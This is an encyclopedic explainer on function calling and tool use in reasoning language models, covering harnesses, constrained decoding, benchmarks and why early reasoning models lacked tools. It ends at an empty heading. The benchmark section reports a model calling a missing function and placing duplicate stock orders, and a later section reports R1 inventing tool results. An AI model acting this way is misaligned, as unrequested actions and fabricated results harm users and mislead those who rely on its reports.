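# Function calling and tool use in reasoning language models

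## Reasoning models, tools and the gap between them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Function calling lets a language model use other software, such as a calculator, a search engine or a company's database. The model writes a request in a fixed form, and a separate program reads and runs it. Reasoning models now make these requests while they are still reasoning. The first ones, released in late 2024 and early 2025, could not, even though ordinary chat models had offered function calling since June 2023.

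### What a language model does on its own

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the text ends. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's post announcing add-ons for its chatbot, states that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". That text may contain good instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

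A model by itself cannot look anything up. It can draw only on what the user has typed and on its training text, which stops at some date and leaves out most private records. It is also unreliable at arithmetic, because it produces the digits of a long sum the way it produces any other tokens. It cannot change anything outside the conversation either, so an email it drafts remains text until a program sends it.

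A sales manager might ask, "How many of our customers in Lyon spent more than the average last quarter?" Answering this requires adding up each customer's purchases for the quarter, averaging those totals over all customers, and counting the customers in Lyon whose totals are above the average. A firm with forty thousand customers needs forty thousand totals, which its database can compute in a moment. The model's training text contains neither the purchase records nor today's date, which is needed to interpret "last quarter."

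A chat model without tools has none of this data, so it should reply that it cannot see the records. It can also write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, for the manager to run. Or it can reply with a made-up number, such as 312, because a plausible number is as easy to generate as any other text. The manager cannot tell from reading the number that it isn't based on the records.

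### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Language models do badly on problems with several steps if they have to answer without working through the steps first. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models on it. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when it answered directly.

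In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this written working a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and showed that prompting alone could produce it. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, reached the highest accuracy then recorded on GSM8K. The usual explanation is that the model reads the steps it has already written as it produces the next one, so it can break a hard question into a series of easier ones.

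Reasoning models are trained to work through problems step by step, a behaviour previously produced by prompting. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes them as a specialised extension of the old trick of telling a model to "think step by step". OpenAI presented the first, o1, in September 2024. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a rule scores them, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely.

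OpenAI did not describe in its announcement how it scored o1's attempts. To score attempts, researchers have since widely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) defines this as training on explicit checks of correctness rather than on a second model's prediction of how good an answer is. The check compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or runs the code for a programming problem against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

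The gain on hard mathematics was large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. These are OpenAI's own figures, with o1 on its highest setting for thinking time. AIME problems are also unusual because each question contains everything a solver needs.

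A reasoning model without tools can't answer the Lyon question, however long it thinks, because it has no access to the purchase records. It would still handle the question better than a chat model, because the question is ambiguous. "The average" could mean the average over all customers or over those in Lyon. Suppose three Lyon customers spent €100, €200 and €600 and the company-wide average is €150. Two of them are above the company's average, but only one is above the Lyon average of €300. Customers who bought nothing last quarter may or may not belong in the calculation, and the company's quarters may not follow the calendar. A model that reasons at length can find these ambiguities, settle them or ask about them, and write a more careful query.

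### Tools, harnesses and agents

The model lacks a tool here. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model, with the model writing the calls and their inputs. A function takes an input and returns an output, so a plus-one function given the number 1 returns 2. Databases, search engines and Python interpreters all fit this definition.

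Function calling is the usual way to connect reasoning models to tools. A developer describes each tool to the model by its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a call as a tool's name and a set of inputs that fit the developer's description. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) credits function calling with letting software parse the model's output and giving developers a uniform way to describe their tools.

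The harness is the program around a model that passes it messages, parses and runs its tool calls, and adds each tool result to the text the model reads next.

The reasoning model now has a harness and one tool, which runs queries on the sales database. It first requests a list of tables and columns, and finds that purchases are in one table and addresses in another. It writes a query for the Lyon customers, but the result lists "Lyon", "LYON" and "Lyon 3e" as three different cities, so it rewrites the query to include all three. The next query computes the average and the count. The database returns 487, and the model reports that number and how it interpreted "average". The example is invented, but the division of labour is typical. The database holds the facts and does the arithmetic, while the model works out what to request and how to interpret the results.

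An agent is a model in a harness that repeats this cycle of reasoning, call and result until it finishes a task. Liao and colleagues write one run of an agent as a sequence, τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T), where each *a* is an action (a tool call or the final answer) and each *o* is an observation (what the tool returned). Long reasoning helps at many points in this sequence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* that a model has to select a tool, construct the request, decide when to send it, verify the response, integrate it and stop at the right point. In the example with three spellings of Lyon, a model that didn't verify the first result would have returned too low a count, and nothing in the database would have flagged the error.

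### Tool use before reasoning models

Researchers were connecting language models to software well before reasoning models appeared. The models that Cobbe and colleagues trained on word problems kept making arithmetic mistakes, so the team added marked calculations to the training solutions. In a problem about Beth, who bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, the solution contains the text <<4*2=8>>. During training, these marks were ordinary tokens. At test time, once the model had written a marked calculation up to the equals sign, a program evaluated it and inserted the result in place of whatever the model would have produced. If the evaluation failed, the model continued generating text on its own.

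Two months later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser through a short list of commands: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, and stop and answer. Because the command format was new to GPT-3, the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, on questions from a single Reddit forum.

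*WebGPT* issued one command after another without explicit reasoning in between. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) added this reasoning through prompting alone. They gave PaLM 540B a few handwritten examples that alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, and let it search Wikipedia. They deleted parts of these examples to compare four approaches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

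| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning and actions | 27.4% | 60.9% |

The combination beat actions alone on both sets but scored slightly below reasoning without search on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA runs to see why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures of the combination. Of the combination's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, often a model repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Their best results, 35.1% and 64.6%, came from starting with one method and switching to the other when the first produced no answer or no clear majority.

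The explanation for *ReAct*'s success is disputed. *ReAct* also did well on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes that performance to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. This objection is serious for the planning results but weaker for the Wikipedia ones, where a search brings in facts however the examples look. The loop of thought, action and observation remained in use despite the dispute, and the Lyon example follows it.

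Both *WebGPT* and *ReAct* relied on people to show the model when to use a tool. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model generate its own training examples. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, took ordinary web text and inserted possible calls to five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The researchers ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. For example, in a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, they would keep a call that divides 400 by 1,400, because its result helps the model predict "29%". Formally, they kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result,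 and τ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls included. Afterwards, whenever the model wrote the mark that precedes a result, software paused the generation, ran the tool and inserted the output.

The trained model scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, with its tools and 14.8% with them switched off. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. But Toolformer could not have answered the Lyon question, even with a database among its tools, because "last quarter" requires getting the date from the calendar before querying the database. The calls in its training data were all independent, so it had no examples of one tool's output serving as another's input, and in the tests it could make at most one call per question.

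Commercial products followed in March 2023, when OpenAI began giving some ChatGPT users a web browser, a Python interpreter and services from outside companies such as Expedia and Wolfram. On 13 June 2023 it opened the mechanism to developers. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a question needs a function and to write the call in a form that fits the developer's description. In one example, almost the same as the Lyon question, the model turns "Who are my top ten customers this month?" into a request for customers by revenue between two dates. The developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back, as Willison (2023) pointed out the same day. He called the feature an implementation of the *ReAct* pattern with models trained to carry it out.

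OpenAI released o1-preview, the early version of o1, in September 2024, when developers had had function calling for fifteen months. The new model did not support it, and neither did DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the following January. In the autumn of 2024, a company with a question about its customers in Lyon could use an OpenAI model that reasoned well about the question or one that could query the database, but OpenAI sold no model that did both.

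## How a function call works, step by step

In the Lyon example, the model only produces a few dozen tokens that name a tool and supply a query. The harness does everything after that, including connecting to the sales database.

### The messages in one call

Before the conversation starts, the developer describes the tool. This description follows OpenAI's format, and other companies' formats are similar.

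```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "query_sales_db",
  "description": "Run one read-only SQL query on the sales database and return the rows. Amounts are in euros.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sql": {"type": "string", "description": "A single SELECT statement"},
      "max_rows": {"type": "integer", "description": "Most rows to return"}
    },
    "required": ["sql", "max_rows"],
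    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The text is in JSON, a common format for structured data. The `description` is an explanation in ordinary English of what the tool does. The `parameters` field is a schema that lists the arguments a call must contain and their types, which here are a piece of text and a whole number.

The model has no separate channel for learning about tools. Software converts the description into tokens and puts them in the prompt, ahead of the manager's question. The model then reasons about the question and, at some point, writes a call. Suppose it wants to know how the database spells "Lyon":

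```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_017",
  "name": "query_sales_db",
  "arguments": "{\"sql\": \"SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers WHERE LOWER(city) LIKE '%lyon%'\", \"max_rows\": 50}"
}
```

A parser has to find this call in the model's output and separate it from ordinary text. Models mark their calls in different ways, so the parser has to match the model. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the parser for each model it tests, and notes that the format could not be found for one family that was reportedly trained to call tools. A mismatched parser can miss every call. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested the small model Phi-4-mini with the parser registered for it, but the parser found no calls and the model scored 0%.

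The arguments arrive as a string, so the harness converts them into data. It should then check that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. In the code in OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, a table maps each tool name to an ordinary Python function, and the harness looks up the name and runs the function with the model's arguments. The harness then adds the result to the conversation:

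```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_017",
  "output": "[\"Lyon\", \"LYON\", \"Lyon 3e\"]"
}
```

The `call_id` ties the result to the request. The harness runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the model reads the three spellings and writes its next query. If a query fails, perhaps because it names a column that doesn't exist, the harness in OpenAI's example returns the error message as the tool's output so the model can correct the query. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without a call.

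The model keeps no memory between these steps, so each one requires the whole conversation as input. In 800 simulated conversations, Kovalenko and Redchych found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, read about 68 tokens for every token it wrote. The 107 million input tokens would have been expensive, but the provider stored and reused the processed text for 93% of them.

Because the harness runs the tool, it also has to enforce permissions. The term "read-only" in the description above is advice to the model and doesn't restrict what a query can do. If the model writes a query that deletes the customer table, the table will be deleted unless the harness rejects the query, asks a person to approve it, or connects through a database account that cannot delete anything.

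### Constrained decoding

A model can leave out a bracket or write "fifty" where the schema requires a number. Constrained decoding prevents such errors during generation. At each step, the model assigns a probability P(t | x) to every token t, given the text x so far. Software works out the set A(x) of tokens that could still lead to a call that fits the schema, masks all the others and rescales:

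P′(t | x) = P(t | x) / Σ P(s | x), summing over all s in A(x), if t is in A(x); otherwise P′(t | x) = 0.

Suppose the model has just written `"max_rows": ` and gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would start a string, 0.3 to `50` and 0.1 to `200`. The schema requires a whole number, so the software removes the quotation mark. The probabilities of `50` and `200` then become 0.75 and 0.25.

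Developers turn on schema enforcement in OpenAI's interface with the `strict` setting in the tool description. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* recommends using it whenever possible. But enforcement guarantees only the form of a call, and the schema above accepts any text as a query, including a query for the wrong quarter.

A mask can hide a mistake. Suppose a tool's `region` argument permits only "north", "south" and "paris", and the model is about to write "lyon". The mask forces it to write one of the permitted values instead, perhaps "south", and the database returns figures for the wrong customers. Without the mask, the harness would have rejected the call and returned an error.

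### Many calls and many tools

Some calls do not depend on each other. The model could request the spellings of Lyon and the company-wide average at the same time, and the harness could run both queries in parallel. The query for the final count has to run afterward because it needs both results. In one run that OpenAI published, the reasoning model o4-mini looked up the internal ID numbers of nine Olympic host cities and searched for news about each. It made 18 calls, one per step, though none needed another's result. In a later run, it requested four ID numbers in a single step.

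A model can also make many calls at once by writing code. If the manager wants the same count for forty cities, the model can write a short program that loops over the cities, calls the database tool for each and prints a table. The harness runs the program, and only the table enters the conversation. This saves many model steps, but one mistake can stop the whole program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which compares three ways of calling tools, counts none of the calls in a model's shell script as correct if the script fails with an error.

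Each tool also needs software to connect it to a harness. Ten applications and twenty services would need 200 connectors if developers wrote one for every pair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. Each application and service implements the protocol once, which makes 30 implementations. A service runs an MCP server, which sends the harness a list of its tools with names, descriptions and argument schemas. The harness shows this list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server, so the steps are the same for the model as before.

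MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych added such labels to the descriptions of 128 simulated tools and compared eight models with and without them. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, no difference was statistically significant, and unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The models were not told to use the labels, and an explicit instruction might have helped. MCP treats the labels as advisory. They would give more protection if the harness asked for approval before every call labeled "destructive" than if it only showed the labels to the model.

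### Where calls go wrong

A model can write a well-formed call to the wrong tool. This happens most easily when tools overlap or their descriptions are vague. If the sales manager's assistant had one tool for orders and another for invoices, it could use either to answer "how much did customers spend?", and the totals would differ whenever an order had not yet been invoiced.

The wording of a description matters too. OpenAI compared two descriptions of a tool that searches text files. One put the rules for writing a search pattern first and gave examples. The other began with general remarks about the tool's speed and uses. OpenAI reports that the first scored 6% higher on a test of calling accuracy, but does not give the size of the test.

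Adding tools makes it harder for the model to choose the right one and lengthens the prompt. If one description takes 150 tokens, a hundred take 15,000, and the model processes them at every step. OpenAI advised in May 2025 that o3 and o4-mini should work within expected reliability with fewer than about 100 tools and 20 arguments per tool, because larger sets went beyond their training data. It also warned that the models might invent calls when a toolset is large and poorly defined. A harness can reduce the load by showing the model only the tools that a task needs. Another approach is to shorten the descriptions, and *Notation Matters* (2026) tests formats that use fewer tokens than JSON.

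A model may also have the right tool but lack a value for a required argument, and make one up. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which models filled missing fields with values such as "my_token" and "card123", which a schema accepts if it only requires text.

A model can also make calls in the wrong order. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that tries to create a file in a folder that does not exist yet. A mistake in the reasoning can also lead the model to skip a call it needs. In one run shown in OpenAI's guide, the model was asked about cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics in the previous 20 years. It reasoned that Paris had not hosted yet, although the Paris Games had taken place in 2024, so it looked up the other four cities correctly but never searched for Paris.

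### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test of these skills, a benchmark with single calls, parallel calls, questions for which no tool is suitable, and longer tasks with several steps. For single-turn questions, a program breaks the model's call into its function name and arguments and compares them with a reference answer, so no other language model has to judge the result.

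The multi-turn part uses simulated services, including a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel agency. It has 200 conversations, each in four versions. In the base version, the model has everything it needs. One variant removes a function for a turn, another removes necessary information, and the last makes the conversation much longer. After each turn, the checker compares the state of the simulated services with the state that the reference calls produce. It also checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the model's results.

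Small models do far worse on multi-turn conversations than on single calls. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that a model from IBM's Granite family scored 87.0% on single-turn calls with questions written for the benchmark, 76.5% on questions from real users and 23.0% on multi-turn conversations. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), another small model scored 95.5% on simple Python calls and 21.9% on multi-turn conversations.

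The larger number of calls in a conversation, each of which can fail, explains only part of this drop. The reference solutions for the 200 base conversations contain 1,142 calls, or about 5.7 each. If a model got each call right 95.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 77% of these conversations. The actual score is less than a third of that. This calculation is rough, because three of the four versions add another difficulty, but it suggests that individual calls become harder within a conversation. The model has to keep track of what earlier calls changed, such as which folder is open or which order it has already placed.

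Training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the same work, further training on tool calls raised the multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but the model's score on recognising benchmark questions that none of its tools could answer fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

Larger models do better on multi-turn conversations, although they still fail many of them. The table shows average accuracy over the four versions.

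| Model | Multi-turn accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | Kovalenko and Redchych |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | Kovalenko and Redchych |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | Zhao and colleagues |

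Neither team tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two sets of results seem comparable, since both teams tested the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 and got similar scores, 71.8% and 70.1%.

xLAM-2, a family of models that specialise in tool calls, surprisingly beats much more capable general models, partly because of how the benchmark checks results. Zhao and colleagues looked at the conversations with a missing function, in which the model should say that it cannot do what the user wants. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 said so at some point in only 10% of these conversations, yet passed 73.5% of them. GPT-5.4 said so in 65.5% and passed 52.0%. The benchmark restores the missing function one turn later, so a model that behaved badly before then can still reach the correct final state and pass.

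The team then audited 78 conversations in which this xLAM-2 model never declined. In 92.3% of them, it had called the function that was missing from its list. In one case, the model ordered 150 Tesla shares while the trading function was missing, then placed a duplicate order when the function was restored. The simulator evidently ran the first order. A harness that checked the list before running the call would have blocked that order.

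Kovalenko and Redchych re-scored the conversations and failed any that contained a repeated write or a destructive call the task did not need. Destructive calls, as they define them, include deleting files, sending messages and spending money. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 64.9% to 59.1%, but it moved ahead of the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2, which fell from 70.1% to 53.6%.

A model also fails a turn if it asks a question where the reference solution makes a call, because the simulated user follows a fixed script and does not answer. In the Lyon example, asking "Do you mean the average over all customers?" would count as a failure. When Kovalenko and Redchych gave the simulated user a set of simple answers, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but the models that seldom asked questions did not improve. So the fixed script lowers some scores by a few points, but most of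 the failures in the table must have other causes.

### The chain of thought between calls

A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before each call, and the harness may keep or discard this text.

Suppose the model decides, before its first query, that "the average" means the average over all customers, that customers with no purchases do not count, and that the company's quarter ends in September. It then requests the spellings of Lyon. If the harness discards the reasoning, the model's next input contains the manager's question, the query and three spellings, but not these decisions. The model has to make them again, which uses more tokens, and it may decide differently. If it now compares customers with the Lyon average, it will give a different count, and nothing in the conversation will show that its interpretation changed.

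OpenAI's Responses API lets developers preserve a model's reasoning between function calls. The model's output contains "reasoning items" alongside its calls. Developers cannot read the full chain of thought, but they can have OpenAI store it, or receive it in encrypted form and send it back with the tool result. According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini were trained with their reasoning preserved between the calls of a turn, so discarding it puts them in a situation unlike their training. The older Chat Completions API does not preserve it. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 (2025) reports that the score on the retail tasks of τ-bench, which tests how an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% after switching to the Responses API and passing back earlier reasoning.

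Anthropic first tried a simpler method, a "think" tool described in March 2025 that only records a thought. The thought stays in the conversation because it is part of a tool call, and the model can use the tool to reason after seeing a result. On τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 37.0% to 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that showed how to use it. On the retail tasks, the tool without the special prompt raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. The prompt therefore contributed to the airline gain. With the Claude 4 models of May 2025, Anthropic introduced interleaved thinking, in which the model reasons between calls without a special tool. The harness has to return the reasoning unchanged with each tool result.

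DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, came with a rule to discard old reasoning whenever a new message arrived. Applied to tool results, this rule would make the model reason through the whole problem again after every call, which DeepSeek argued wastes tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, instead keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it only when the user writes a new message. The calls and results stay in the conversation even after the reasoning is discarded.

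A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness eventually has to remove or shorten part of the conversation. It can delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each move works much like a function call. The harness accepts a structured JSON message containing exactly one action, and one type of action needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. If the message is invalid, the harness makes the model try again, according to the documentation from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

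OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, and OpenAI examined the runs to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, although the model could still see its past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens.

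OpenAI had an interest in this result, since the low score was its own model's. But ARC Prize itself found a larger gap in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does.

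| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at $18,817 against $26,098. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

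Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the bottom row of the table, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%, but if "none" means that the model writes little or no hidden reasoning, the harness has little to preserve. Compaction probably accounts for much of the gain there, because it keeps a summary of what the model has already seen and done. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two features, so their individual effects are unknown. The gain may also be unusually large because these games depend heavily on remembering what earlier moves revealed; on τ-bench's retail tasks, the gains were only a few points.

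ARC Prize reports the two scores separately because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, so its score is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model, so its score is a better guide to what a customer would get. Mixing the two produces misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

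## Why the first reasoning models could not call tools

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's server rejected any o1-preview request that included a tool description. It returned the error "tools is not supported in this model", and the request never reached the model.

The error shows that OpenAI did not offer function calling with o1-preview, but it does not show that the model would have used tools badly. A company can withhold a feature that its model could handle.

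Developers could also work around the restriction by asking the model to write commands as ordinary text and having their own program run them. A developer in the forum thread *O1 is useless (for us and our use cases)* suggested letting an ordinary chat model call o1 as a tool. Some developers evidently found a way, because OpenAI reported in December 2024 that developers had built "agentic applications" for customer support and supply-chain decisions with o1-preview.

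### From o1-preview to o3

OpenAI announced o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. According to *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), developers could not yet use function calling, streaming (sending an answer as the model writes it) or system messages (a developer's standing instructions to the model). In ChatGPT, o1-preview could not browse the web or accept uploaded files and images. OpenAI described it as an early model and expected to add these features later.

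When OpenAI added streaming to o1-preview and o1-mini, the server still rejected tools and system messages. Someone replied in a forum thread that the team was working on both.

OpenAI added function calling to o1 on 17 December 2024, with the version o1-2024-12-17. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) describes it as "a new post-trained version" of the o1 released in ChatGPT two weeks earlier. Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The new version also supported structured outputs, which make an answer fit a developer's JSON schema, and developer messages, which serve the same purpose as system messages.

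DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that the model "cannot leverage tools, such as search engines and calculators", and that its structured output is worse than that of existing models. In May, DeepSeek (2025) announced an updated R1 with function calling and JSON output.

*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) presented the first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives examples of tool use within the chain of thought, such as cropping an image, searching the web or analysing data with Python.

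| Date | Model | Tool use at release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | None |
| 17 December 2024 | o1-2024-12-17 | Function calling |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | None |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Tools within the chain of thought |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Function calling |

OpenAI took 96 days to go from a reasoning model without function calling to one with it, and DeepSeek took 128, so both companies overcame the obstacle quickly, whatever it was.

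### Running the models with tools anyway

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, gave early reasoning models tools through its own harnesses. Its tasks involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and an agent must solve them by entering commands on a computer and reacting to the results. In an evaluation dated the day o1-preview launched, METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested before. It also warned that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do.

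METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* describes one such harness. R1 had no native function calling, so METR told it to write each command inside a marked block of text. The harness ran the first block and discarded everything after it. At each step, R1 wrote a plan, three possible commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. R1 then scored each command twice from −2 to 2, and the harness ran the command with the highest average.

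With this help, R1 could use a command line. METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts about 35 minutes. This was slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic chat model from October 2024 without long reasoning. DeepSeek's statement that R1 "cannot" use tools is accurate about the product it released but, given this result, too strong if it means that the model was incapable of using them.

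R1's reasoning added almost nothing on METR's tasks. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model as R1, reached about 33 minutes. METR found this surprising because R1 was far ahead of V3 on problems that a model answers in one go. R1 led by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both sets of programming problems. It led by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and by 3 on Aider-Polyglot, in which a model edits existing code.

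METR also tested R1 on six machine learning research problems, using a different harness. Given 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile, and about as well as o1 did in one hour. V3 and GPT-4o performed similarly to R1.

On its general tasks, METR reports a much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview than between V3 and R1. If training a model to reason at length generally made it worse at using tools, o1-preview should not have gained so much over GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact, since METR used different harnesses for some models, but it suggests that R1's weakness came from something particular to its training or to how METR ran it.

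METR's harness may have limited R1's performance by removing the chain of thought from the conversation after each step. METR made this change because it improved results on practice tasks, but a model trained with its earlier reasoning available might have needed it. METR described its efforts to improve R1's performance as moderate, and less than a week of adjusting the harness had already raised the practice scores noticeably. The 35-minute figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

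### What the training rewarded

R1 may have been weak at calling tools because its training consisted largely of questions it could answer in a single uninterrupted response. Guo and colleagues describe the method most fully for R1-Zero, an experimental model they trained by reinforcement learning alone. They prompted it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model could not stop to receive outside information and then continue.

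During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit the team later doubled. A rule-based score gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the tags. When the model wrote a program, software ran and tested it only after the model had finished writing. The test results were turned into a score, so the model never had an error message to read and respond to.

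Guo and colleagues then trained R1 on reasoning problems with the same kind of rewards. If no attempt contains a working tool call, reinforcement learning cannot directly teach the model when a call helps.

Training that rewards correct answers could also teach a model to invent tool results. Suppose a model writes a line of Python in its reasoning, then writes the output it expects, and reaches the correct answer. Training would reinforce the invented output along with the rest of the response. METR saw this kind of behaviour in R1, which sometimes wrote a tool call and continued with a made-up result when no tool had run. METR suggested that a lack of further post-training might explain such failures, but it did not test the cause.

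R1's difficulties with debugging also fit this explanation. During training, R1-Zero learned to recheck its own reasoning, and Guo and colleagues noticed a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait" when it did so. In METR's tasks, though, R1 often failed to fix its own code over several attempts and kept using approaches that were not working. Its training had given it much practice in checking its own written reasoning but little in working out why a program crashed, which is a different skill.

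This explanation is harder to apply to o1-preview, because OpenAI did not publish its training problems or scoring rules. The training may have included tasks with tools, which would help explain why o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o in METR's tests.

### A Python tool that the models did not use

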